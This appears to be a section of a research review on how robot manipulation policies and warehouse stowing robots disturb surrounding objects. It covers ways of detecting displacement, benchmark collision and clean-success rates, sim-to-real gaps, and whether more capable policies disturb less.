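### Substitutes for exact positions

A person who watches the robot can recognize a fallen glass or a crushed box without special software, and can often judge whether a push was necessary. But hardly anyone would notice that a bottle had moved 5 mm, and some contacts happen out of view. People may also disagree about borderline cases. In *Stow*, Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) had observers label the outcomes of 100,000 attempts by Amazon's robots to put items on warehouse shelves. *Stow* calls one category, which includes items that stick out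 of their bin, a "subjective catchall". It doesn't report how often two observers agreed on a label, so it's hard to judge how reliable the labels are.

Software can instead compare an image from before the episode with one from after it. If the image is 640 pixels wide and covers a metre of table, each pixel spans about 1.6 mm, so an object that slides 1 cm sideways shifts by about six pixels. A 2 mm nudge shifts it by about one pixel, which is easy to confuse with camera noise. Movement directly away from the camera is harder to see, and an object that the robot moves and puts back looks undisturbed. False alarms are also a problem, as they were for Trabucco and colleagues' room-tidying software, and real cameras and changing light would probably make them more common.

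Tracking objects throughout the video can detect temporary movements, but the arm tends to block the camera's view of an object just before touching it. Jiang and colleagues used two depth cameras to track the target in their experiments on grasping with touch. When both cameras lost sight of the target, the policy could no longer reliably estimate its position. They tracked only the target, but measuring disturbance would also require tracking every neighbouring object.

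Force and touch sensors can detect contacts that are hidden from cameras. Jiang and colleagues' robot hand had 508 small sensors on its four fingertips, and software estimated further forces from the currents in the finger motors. But fingertip sensors don't register a knock from the forearm, and a force reading alone doesn't identify the object the hand touched. In Deng and colleagues' simulated pot-lifting task, harder contact tended to go with larger displacement of other objects, although force is a poor guide to the displacement of light objects that slide easily.

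Soft objects are a particular problem for force sensing. Hudson and colleagues describe a soft toy in a plastic bag that caught on the edge of a bin, bent downwards and fell out. The robot didn't detect this because the toy compressed easily. They also estimated how much space the robot could make in a bin. Estimates from vision alone were 36 mm too low on average. Adding contact data from earlier pushes removed almost all of this bias, but the errors still had a standard deviation of 34 mm. Errors of that size would make a 1 cm threshold for displacement meaningless, although available space and displacement are different quantities.

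A vision-language model could replace the human observer. The judge that Deng and colleagues tested rarely raised false alarms, but it missed so many collisions that it would have put the collision rate at 26% instead of the true 42%. If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Let $c$ be the true collision rate, $s$ the share of collisions that the judge detects, $f$ the share of clean attempts that it wrongly flags, and $m$ the share of all attempts that it flags. Then:

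$$m = s\,c + f\,(1-c) \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

For this judge, $s$ is about 0.56 and $f$ about 0.04. If it flags 20% of a policy's attempts, the true rate is probably about 31%. A true difference of 10 percentage points between two policies would appear as about 5 points. But these error rates come from simulated images, for which the simulator supplied the correct answers. Before using the correction on a real robot, researchers would have to label a sample of real recordings and measure the judge's errors on it.

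### Trials that counted disturbances, and trials that didn't

According to Rasouli and colleagues, one shelf-picking contest penalized robots for picking up the wrong object. Most researchers have not followed this example. Of the four groups in the table below, only the first two give figures for disturbance:

| Trials | Number | What counted as disturbance | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasouli and colleagues, π0 trained without clutter | 216 | Any contact with a distractor | 38% of trials |
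| The same policy after training with clutter | 216 | Any contact with a distractor | 27% of trials |
| Deng and colleagues, three policies | 25 each | Shoving the pot | 1, 5 and 0 trials |
| Chen and colleagues | 167 | Not counted | 83.9% success |
| Jiang and colleagues, eight policies | 200 in total | Not counted | 56% to 96% success |

Rasouli and colleagues tested four skills on a UR5e arm, each in nine arrangements for every distractor count (0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16). They don't say whether observers, cameras or sensors detected the contacts. A sixth of the scenes had no distractors, so no collision could be counted in them. In the other 180 scenes, the collision rate must have been about 46% before training with clutter and 32% after.

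The fall in collisions came entirely from failed trials. Before the extra training, 14% of all trials succeeded with a collision and 24% failed with one. Afterwards, the figures were 17% and 10%. Failed trials with a collision became rarer partly because the robot failed less often, but the share of failures that included a collision also fell, from about 45% to 29%. The share of successes that included a collision hardly changed.

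Deng and colleagues repeated their can-and-pot task on a real Piper arm. The policy trained on success alone shoved the pot in one trial and put the can in place without shoving the pot in four. A policy trained with RL-ZVP, which uses the policy's own uncertainty as an additional training signal, shoved the pot in five trials and put the can in place without shoving the pot in two. The policy that was also rewarded for avoiding contact never shoved the pot and put the can in place in six trials. These counts exclude contact with anything other than the pot.

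Running 25 trials per policy is enough to detect only large differences reliably. A policy that shoves the pot in 11% of attempts has about a one-in-twenty chance of never shoving it in 25 trials. Researchers would need about 350 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between collision rates of 40% and 30%, which is a lot of work if someone has to put everything back by hand after each trial.

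*VLSA* also tests the AEGIS safety filter on a real Franka arm, in two tasks with two arrangements of obstacles each. Without the filter, π0.5 hit the obstacles, and with it the arm avoided them. The results are only in a video, with no number of trials or collision rate, so they show that the filter can work on a real arm but not how often it does. On the real robot, the filter located obstacles with one external camera instead of two viewpoints. One camera may see only the near side of a milk carton, and the ellipsoid around the carton could then be too small for the safety proof to apply.

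Chen and colleagues tested their student policy on 41 objects in 17 cluttered scenes. The robot removed objects from each scene one after another, so each attempt started with whatever the previous one had left behind. A toppled box might make the next grasp harder, or easier if it uncovered the target, and the success rate combines both effects. They measured the reduction in contact force only in simulation.

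Jiang and colleagues tested each policy five times in each of five scenes. They report success and, for the successful attempts, how long they took and how often the robot lifted its hand, but not how much it disturbed neighbouring objects. In one demonstration, the policy with touch sensing took over after a policy without it had failed, and they remark that the first policy had already disturbed the scene. They plan to release videos of all their trials, so other researchers could count the disturbances.

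### Dropped and damaged items in a warehouse

Warehouses can provide far larger samples. Amazon stores goods in fabric shelving units with small, densely packed bins, and elastic bands across the front keep items from falling out. In the system that Hudson and colleagues describe, one robot pulls the bands aside and another inserts the item. The second robot holds the item between two small conveyor belts and can push other items aside with a thin aluminium plank. Trained networks interpret the camera images, but engineers wrote the movements by hand, so a learned policy might produce better or worse figures than this system.

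The observers counted an attempt as a defect if an item fell to the floor, if the robot damaged something, or if they noticed another problem that someone would have to fix:

| Outcome | Direct insertion or stacking | Pushing neighbours aside | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 90.7% | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| Item not inserted, but no harm done | 5.7% | 23.7% | 9.3% |
| Defect | 3.6% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

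In all, items fell to the floor in 3.77% of attempts, and 0.24% ended in damage. At the robots' average rate of 224 stored items per hour, that would be about ten falls an hour and one case of damage roughly every hour and a half. Hudson and colleagues compare the robots' speed with that of human workers, who averaged 243 items per hour, but do not compare their defects.

The 3.77% combines falls of the item the robot was inserting with falls of items already in the bin. A neighbouring item can spring out when the new one catches on it, and a misplaced elastic band can fling the new item back out. Problems with the bands caused 19% of the falls.

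Damage is somewhat easier to divide between the item in hand and its neighbours. The plank damaged items already in the bin in 6% of the damage cases, or about 15 of the 100,000 attempts. In another 14%, the robot damaged a book while inserting it, and in 10% it crushed a light box in its grip, so about a quarter of the damage was clearly to the item in hand. More than a quarter came from falls, which could involve either kind of item, and Hudson and colleagues don't break down the rest. The best available estimate from the deployment is therefore that between about 15 and 185 attempts per 100,000 damaged a neighbour.

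Defects were nearly three times as common when the robot pushed neighbours aside as when it inserted items directly. Pushing probably caused some of the difference, but the robot mostly pushed in fuller bins, where any method would be riskier, because the software used direct insertion whenever there was enough room. Moving a neighbour didn't itself count as a defect. Under a 1 cm displacement rule, almost every successful push would have counted as a disturbance, even though it was meant to make room.

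A newer version of the software uses learned predictions to choose the item, the bin and the movement. It looks for the choice with the highest expected number of stored items per hour:

$$p\,\frac{N+1}{T+t_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{N}{T+t_0}$$

Here $N$ is the number of items the robot has stored so far, $T$ is the time it has taken, and $p$ is the probability that the next attempt succeeds. The attempt takes $t_1$ seconds if it succeeds and $t_0$ if it fails. In a separate test, this version raised the rate from about 308 to 326 items per hour. Hudson and colleagues report only the speed for that test, so it is unclear whether the new version also changed how many items the robot dropped.

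The formula has no term for harm, so a failure affects the rate only through the time it takes. Among direct insertions, attempts that ended in a defect took about 10 seconds on average, while those in which the robot safely kept hold of the item took about 18. Dropping an item therefore lowers the expected rate less than failing safely. The reward in the simulated kitchens similarly left out the toaster. Other rules do limit what the robot may do, such as one against putting heavy items high up. Hudson and colleagues also acknowledge that a safe failure loses only time, while a fall or damage requires a person to fix it. They write that further expansion will require a disproportionate focus on reducing defects.

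In its public description of Vulcan, a robot that stores items in the same kind of bins, Amazon makes the stronger claim that the robot senses how much force it is applying and "can stop short of doing any damage". Vulcan has a similar ruler-like tool to the robot in Hudson and colleagues' study, which suggests that their figures come from Vulcan. If they do, Vulcan usually stops before doing damage, but not always.

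### Do simulated rates predict real ones?

Success rates in SIMPLER, the simulator used in *Distracted Robot*, correlate highly with real ones, but collision rates may not. In Rasouli and colleagues' experiments, π0 succeeded in 47% of trials both in simulation and on the real robot. However, it collided in 84% of simulated trials and 38% of real ones, and succeeded cleanly in 9% of simulated trials and 33% of real ones.

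This comparison shows that the same success rate can go with very different collision rates, but it doesn't prove that the simulator exaggerates collisions. The real robot had a larger workspace, some of its scenes had no distractors, and Rasouli and colleagues had trained the policy further on demonstrations from that robot. A proper test would run several policies in matched pairs of simulated and real scenes and count collisions the same way in both.

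There is also a physical reason to expect disturbance to transfer less well than success. If a robot knocks an object and it slides away at speed $v$, friction stops it after a distance of:

$$x = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

Here $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. An object that starts sliding at 0.3 m/s travels about 1.5 cm if $\mu$ is 0.3, and about 0.9 cm if $\mu$ is 0.5. A modest error in the simulated friction can therefore change whether the displacement exceeds a 1 cm threshold without affecting whether the robot completes its task.

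Deng and colleagues saw a large difference between simulation and the real robot. When the can was to the left of the pot, their policies sometimes reached for it with the right arm and struck the pot. In simulation, this could push the pot unrealistically far, sometimes far enough to be wrongly counted as a success. The pot moved much less on the real robot, which they attribute to real contact dynamics and limits on the arm's force and speed. RL-ZVP shoved the pot most often in both settings. Simulation may therefore rank policies correctly even when its distances are wrong, but three policies are too few to establish this.

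For dexterous hands, the published results on transfer cover only success. Chen and colleagues' policy did about as well on the real robot as in simulation. They had adjusted the simulated arm and hand to move like the real ones, but this doesn't correct the simulated weight or friction of the surrounding objects. During the safety training, they also turned off collisions between the hand and the table, and ended an episode if a fingertip sank too far into the surface. The forces in that simulation therefore don't include the hand pressing on the table.

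Jiang and colleagues reproduced the policy, and their version succeeded in about half of its simulated attempts. On the real robot, it made fast, unsafe movements and kept pushing down after its hand had reached the table, until they had to use the emergency stop.

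## Whether more capable policies disturb less or more

Published results are mixed on whether more capable policies disturb other objects less. Policies that succeed more often usually have a higher clean success rate too, but in some experiments they also collide in more of their episodes, and a smaller share of their successes are clean. If policies became more careful as they improved, they would not need separate training to leave other objects alone.

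Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "more capable". It can mean that a robot has learned the same task better, that one policy outperforms another on the same benchmark, or that a policy has learned from more demonstrations.

### Learning the same task better

The kitchen experiments by Ni and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the first of these. Before they added a penalty for disturbance, they improved the policy's design and trained it for longer, and the reward stayed the same throughout:

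| Training without a penalty | Success rate | Clean success rate | Success with disturbance | Clean share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline, 20 million frames | 61.7% | 29.8% | 31.9% | 48% |
| Improved policy, 20 million frames | 73.3% | 31.7% | 41.6% | 43% |
| Improved policy, 45 million frames | 82.7% | 35.5% | 47.2% | 43% |

Success rose by 21 percentage points and clean success by less than six. Most of the improvement therefore consisted of deliveries that disturbed something.

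The clean share fell when the design changed, then stayed the same during the longer training. Versions that also learned a prediction task had clean shares of 43% to 46%, again with no consistent change between 20 and 45 million frames. Ni and colleagues also tried 12 variants of the design in their tuning kitchens. Success ranged from 53% to 74% and the clean share from 22% to 29%, but the two were almost unrelated (correlation about 0.2). More skill at this task didn't make a successful delivery more likely to be clean.

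A lower clean share doesn't prove that the robot moved less carefully, though. Suppose half of its deliveries in open kitchens are clean, and a quarter of those in cramped kitchens. If it can deliver only in open kitchens at first, its clean share is 50%. Once it delivers equally often in both, its clean share falls to 37.5%, even though it moves as carefully as before in each.

The overall disturbance rate could also have gone either way, because Ni and colleagues don't report how many failed episodes included a disturbance. Let $f$ be the share of failures with a disturbance, and assume that it was the same for the first and last policies in the table. The two overall rates are then equal when:

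$$31.9 + 38.3f = 47.2 + 17.3f \;\Rightarrow\; f \approx 0.73$$

The better policy disturbed something in fewer episodes overall if more than 73% of failures included a disturbance, and in more episodes if the share was lower.

The reward made a clearer difference than skill did. Policies trained with the penalty in a second stage succeeded about as often as the last policy in the table, but 58% of their successes were clean, compared with 43% for that policy.

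### Different policies on the same benchmark

Two benchmarks allow a comparison of VLA policies in clutter. In *Distracted Robot*, three policies attempted every task: π0, CogACT and SpatialVLA, which its developers optimized for spatial understanding. RoboPRO also has results for three, X-VLA, π0 and the newer π0.5:

| Benchmark | Policy | Success rate | Clean success rate | Collision rate | Clean share |
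|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Distracted Robot* | SpatialVLA | 24.0% | 8.4% | 68.4% | 35% |
| | π0 | 47.0% | 9.3% | 84.0% | 20% |
| | CogACT | 48.0% | 10.2% | 87.2% | 21% |
| RoboPRO, with obstacles | X-VLA | 40% | 28% | 39% | 70% |
| | π0 | 47% | 33% | 45% | 70% |
| | π0.5 | 61% | 48% | 32% | 79% |

In *Distracted Robot*, the policies that succeeded more often also collided more often. CogACT completed twice as many tasks as SpatialVLA, but its clean success rate was less than two points higher.

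Success in clutter is an awkward measure of capability here because collisions can cause failures. Success in the original scenes, without the added objects, avoids this problem and gives the same ranking, with SpatialVLA at 58.7%, π0 at 71.1% and CogACT at 74.3%.

Rasouli and colleagues tested Octo and OpenVLA on only some of the tasks, so these two policies don't belong in the ranking. Still, Octo's results show that a policy can have both a low success rate and a high collision rate. It succeeded in 12% of episodes and collided in 87%.

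The RoboPRO results look more encouraging because π0.5 had both the highest success rate and the lowest collision rate. It beat X-VLA on both measures at every density from 6 to 15 obstacles. Li and colleagues conclude that "task competence and collision avoidance are not in tension".

That conclusion is based on comparing π0.5 with X-VLA, and π0 doesn't fit it. π0 succeeded more often than X-VLA but also collided more often. Without obstacles, X-VLA had the lowest success rate of the three policies and the lowest collision rate, at 9%, compared with 12% for π0.5 and 15% for π0.

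π0.5's lead in clean share also depends on where each policy succeeded. The kitchen with the refrigerator and deep cabinets, where successes were least often clean, accounted for about 41% of X-VLA's successes in clutter but only 27% of π0.5's. If we calculate the clean share in each room and give the rooms equal weight, X-VLA reaches about 75% and π0.5 about 79%. The gap shrinks from nine points to about four, and rounding in the published rates makes even that figure uncertain.

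In a comparison on 12 tasks of medium difficulty, which combines scenes with and without obstacles, the clean share was about 85% for all three policies, although success ranged from 41% for X-VLA to 65% for π0.5. When Li and colleagues reworded the instructions or changed the objects in these tasks, X-VLA had the lowest collision rate.

In the difficult kitchen, X-VLA and π0.5 both succeeded in 65% of cluttered episodes, but X-VLA succeeded cleanly in 33% and π0.5 in 39%. Because their overall success rates were equal, π0.5 may have moved more carefully there. However, each policy ran only 400 episodes in that kitchen, so the six-point difference could be chance.

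The two BEHAVIOR-1K policies from 2025 disturbed non-target objects at similar rates. Rasouli and colleagues found that the winner had a higher Q-score than Comet (0.256 against 0.192) and slightly more violations against non-target objects (0.35 per attempt against 0.31). Over 200 attempts, the difference is about eight violations, which could easily be chance, and half of it comes from the lunchbox chore.

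The number of non-target violations depended far more on the chore than on the policy. These violations occurred in eight chores, and the two policies had identical averages in four of them. One of the four was chopping an onion, where both policies averaged 0.8 violations even though the winner's Q-score was more than twice the other's. Both policies build on π0.5, which may be why their violations were so similar.

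For target objects, Comet averaged 0.59 violations and the winner averaged 0.53. But 48 of Comet's roughly 117 violations happened while it was cooking bacon. Without that chore, it would have had about a third fewer violations than the winner.

### Success and collisions within one policy's episodes

A policy's clean success rate can rise just because it succeeds more often. It is therefore worth comparing the actual rate with the one we would expect if success and collisions were unrelated:

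$$\text{CSR}_{\text{unrelated}} = \text{SR}\,(1 - \text{CR})$$

Let $c_S$ be the share of successes that include a collision and $c_F$ the share of failures that do. The difference between the actual and expected rates is then:

$$\text{CSR} - \text{SR}\,(1-\text{CR}) = \text{SR}\,(1-\text{SR})\,(c_F - c_S)$$

The actual rate is higher than expected whenever collisions are more common in failures than in successes. This was true of all six results:

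| Benchmark | Policy | Clean success if unrelated | Actual clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Distracted Robot* | SpatialVLA | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| | π0 | 7.5% | 9.3% |
| | CogACT | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| RoboPRO, with obstacles | X-VLA | 24% | 28% |
| | π0 | 26% | 33% |
| | π0.5 | 41% | 48% |

In *Distracted Robot*, each policy collided less often when it succeeded, but the policies with more successes collided more often overall. The lower collision rate in successful episodes isn't evidence that skill prevents collisions, because a collision can cause a failure, and a crowded scene makes both more likely. We therefore can't use the relation within one policy's episodes to predict what will happen when a better policy replaces it.

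The table also shows why SpatialVLA and π0 had similar clean success rates. SpatialVLA succeeded about half as often as π0 but avoided collisions in about twice as many episodes (32% against 16%), so their expected clean success rates are nearly the same.

The other experiments don't allow this calculation. Ni and colleagues report no overall disturbance rate, and the BEHAVIOR-1K study counts violations rather than episodes with a violation. LIBERO-Safety is a poor source for ranking policies on this question because, under its rule, an episode with a collision can't count as a success. A policy that succeeds in 80% of its episodes therefore can't collide in more than 20%.

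### Policies that never get near other objects

A robot that freezes at the start of every episode never hits anything. A more capable policy gets further into its task, so it has more opportunities to disturb something. Suppose that the robot comes close enough to a non-target object to hit it in a share $e$ of episodes, and that it does hit something in a share $h$ of those. The collision rate is:

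$$\text{CR} = e\,h$$

For example, a weak policy might get close to other objects in half of its episodes and hit something in 60% of those, for a collision rate of 30%. A better policy might get close in 95% of its episodes and hit something in 40% of those, for a collision rate of 38%. The better policy collides more often overall, even though it is less likely to hit something when it gets close.

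No study of these policies reports $e$, but failures without a collision give some indication of how often a policy didn't get far enough to hit anything. The next table divides each policy's episodes into four outcomes:

| Benchmark | Policy | Clean success | Success with collision | Failure with collision | Failure without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Distracted Robot* | SpatialVLA | 8% | 16% | 53% | 23% |
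| | π0 | 9% | 38% | 46% | 7% |
| | CogACT | 10% | 38% | 49% | 3% |
| RoboPRO, with obstacles | X-VLA | 28% | 12% | 27% | 33% |
| | π0 | 33% | 14% | 31% | 22% |
| | π0.5 | 48% | 13% | 19% | 20% |

SpatialVLA had a lower collision rate than CogACT only because it failed more often without a collision. These failures made up 23% of SpatialVLA's trials and 3% of CogACT's, while SpatialVLA had slightly fewer clean successes. For fetching objects without touching others, its lower collision rate therefore offers no benefit except that more of its failures are harmless.

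The same pattern explains why X-VLA collided less often than π0 in RoboPRO. X-VLA had fewer clean successes, and its collision rate was lower only because it failed without a collision more often. π0.5 collided less often than X-VLA even though it had 13 points fewer failures without a collision, because it had 20 points more clean successes. Doing less therefore can't explain its lower collision rate.

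A policy that fails without a collision may be timid, or it may have steered the robot around every obstacle and then missed the grasp. Rasouli and colleagues suggest that SpatialVLA collided less because of its better spatial understanding, and it had the highest clean share in their experiment. But its success rate also fell fastest as scenes became more cluttered, so a disproportionate number of its successes probably came from scenes with fewer objects to hit.

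The policies also succeeded in different scenes. π0 succeeded in only about 45% of the scenes where CogACT did, although their overall success rates were almost the same. Any difference between their clean shares may therefore reflect the scenes as well as the policies.

Taking longer doesn't seem to explain the extra collisions. CogACT and SpatialVLA both used about 37% of their allowed steps and π0 used 47%, so π0 should have collided most often if longer runs were the main cause. Carrying the target doesn't explain the ranking either, because π0 was the least likely to fail to grasp its target but collided slightly less often than CogACT.

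For household chores, one way to correct for exposure is to divide violations by the work done. Over 200 attempts, the 2025 winner's Q-score is equivalent to about 51 complete chores, and Comet's to about 38. The winner therefore has about 1.3 non-target violations per chore's worth of work and Comet about 1.6, which reverses their order. This correction is crude because a robot can handle many objects without reaching any sub-goal.

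Exposure, $e$, can't keep growing as policies improve. Once a robot gets close to other objects in nearly every episode, $e$ is near 1, and further changes in the collision rate must come from how the robot moves around those objects. The most successful tabletop policies in *SafeVLA-Bench* probably had $e$ near 1, and at least 18% of their episodes were still unsafe, though not always because the robot disturbed an object.

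### More demonstrations

Cui and colleagues tested whether more demonstrations make π0.5 safer. They trained one version on 50 demonstrations per task and another on 500, then tested both with unfamiliar objects in simulated human hands as obstacles. With more demonstrations, the success rate rose from 48.9% to 51.3% and the collision rate fell from 12.7% to 10.0%. The movements also became slightly smoother and faster.

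The differences are too small to support Cui and colleagues' interpretation that performance and safety improved together. The success rate of the version with more demonstrations had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across training seeds, more than twice the gain. If each version ran the benchmark's usual 150 episodes, the collision rates correspond to 19 and 15 collisions. Researchers would need about 2,200 episodes per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

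More frequent stalling, at least, doesn't explain the drop in the collision rate. If collisions were the only violations, about 38% to 39% of episodes in both versions failed without a collision.

RoboPRO similarly compares the half-and-half training set with the full set, which has twice as many demonstrations and the same mix of scenes. Doubling the data raised π0.5's success rate in clutter by about one percentage point and lowered its success rate in clean scenes by about two. These changes could also be due to chance.

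Neither experiment is much evidence about the effect of capability, because the policy hardly became more successful with ten times as many demonstrations in one or twice as many in the other. The content of the demonstrations mattered much more than their number. Training π0.5 on demonstrations with obstacles instead of without them more than doubled its clean success rate in RoboPRO's clutter.

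Learned policies could improve a lot on both measures. The motion planner that generated Cui and colleagues' demonstrations succeeded in 87% of episodes in the same test and never collided. The planner had exact information about the scene, which π0.5 has to infer from images, but its result shows that the tasks don't require a trade-off between finishing and leaving other objects alone.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

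Results from *Distracted Robot* and RoboPRO may differ because the two benchmarks count disturbances differently. Touching objects more gently doesn't improve a policy's result in *Distracted Robot*, but it may in RoboPRO. π0 had a success rate of 47% on both benchmarks, but 20% of its successes were clean on one and 70% on the other. This 50-point gap is more than three times the largest gap between two policies on the same benchmark. Even if the counting rules explain only part of it, they could easily reverse the ranking of two similar policies.

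Training may matter even more. Half of RoboPRO's demonstrations show a planner steering around obstacles, so a policy that copies them more accurately should also avoid obstacles better. The policies in *Distracted Robot* learned from general robot recordings, which had no such systematic examples of avoidance. On this view, a policy gets better at avoiding other objects only if its training teaches it to. The kitchen experiments fit this view well, because training with the penalty raised the clean share and longer training without it didn't. RoboPRO fits it less well, because π0.5's clean share in clutter was hardly higher after training among obstacles than after training without them.

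A robot that reaches for the wrong object fails its task and probably moves something it shouldn't. A policy that recognized its target more reliably should therefore succeed more often and disturb less. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) found that success rates fell by more than half when five or more other objects were near the target, and it attributes almost the entire drop to policies approaching or grasping the wrong object. But better recognition alone isn't enough to reduce disturbance. In *Distracted Robot*, CogACT usually got closer to the right object than π0 did, but still collided slightly more often.

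Even TiPToP, the best system in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, did much worse in clutter, although it was nearly twice as successful as the best general-purpose policy. These results cover only success and types of failure, so they don't show whether TiPToP also moved fewer objects.

There are also only three policies, so the ranking by collision rate would match the ranking by success one time in six by chance. The policies differ in design and pretraining too, so even a reliable ranking wouldn't show that capability caused the differences in collision rate.

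Most comparisons of VLA policies that report both success and disturbance come from one group, researchers at Huawei, who produced *Distracted Robot*, RoboPRO and the BEHAVIOR-1K study. A preference for one answer is unlikely to explain the results, since two of the three studies suggest opposite answers. More comparisons from other groups would still be useful.

### A comparison that would isolate capability

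A better experiment would save copies of one policy at several points during training. Their success rates might range from 20% to 90%, while the design, the robot and the type of training data stayed the same. Each copy would attempt the same scenes several times. Researchers could then compare disturbance only in scenes that both a weaker and a stronger copy can complete. Otherwise, the stronger copy's clean share could fall just because it also succeeds in harder scenes.

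Studies would also have to measure exposure, such as how long any part of the robot, or anything it carries, stays within 5 cm of a non-target object. The number of collisions per minute spent that close would help distinguish policies that avoid nearby objects from policies that have few collisions because they move little.

Emukpere and colleagues record both whether the robot grasped any object and whether it grasped the right one. With both measures, researchers could tell whether disturbance fell because the robot moved more precisely or because it chose the wrong object less often.

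The simulator should save every object's position and every contact force, so that researchers can apply several rules for counting disturbances to the same episodes. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tests how much its results depend on the definition of contact, though it studies robots that navigate rather than manipulate objects. If the more capable policy disturbed less under one rule and more under another, a single collision rate would be misleading.

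An experiment to test whether more capable policies disturb less would need two sets of training data, one with demonstrations that avoid other objects and one with no other objects present. If disturbance per minute of exposure fell as task success rose with both sets, greater skill alone would reduce disturbance. If it fell only with the first, developers would have to teach avoidance deliberately, however capable their policies became.
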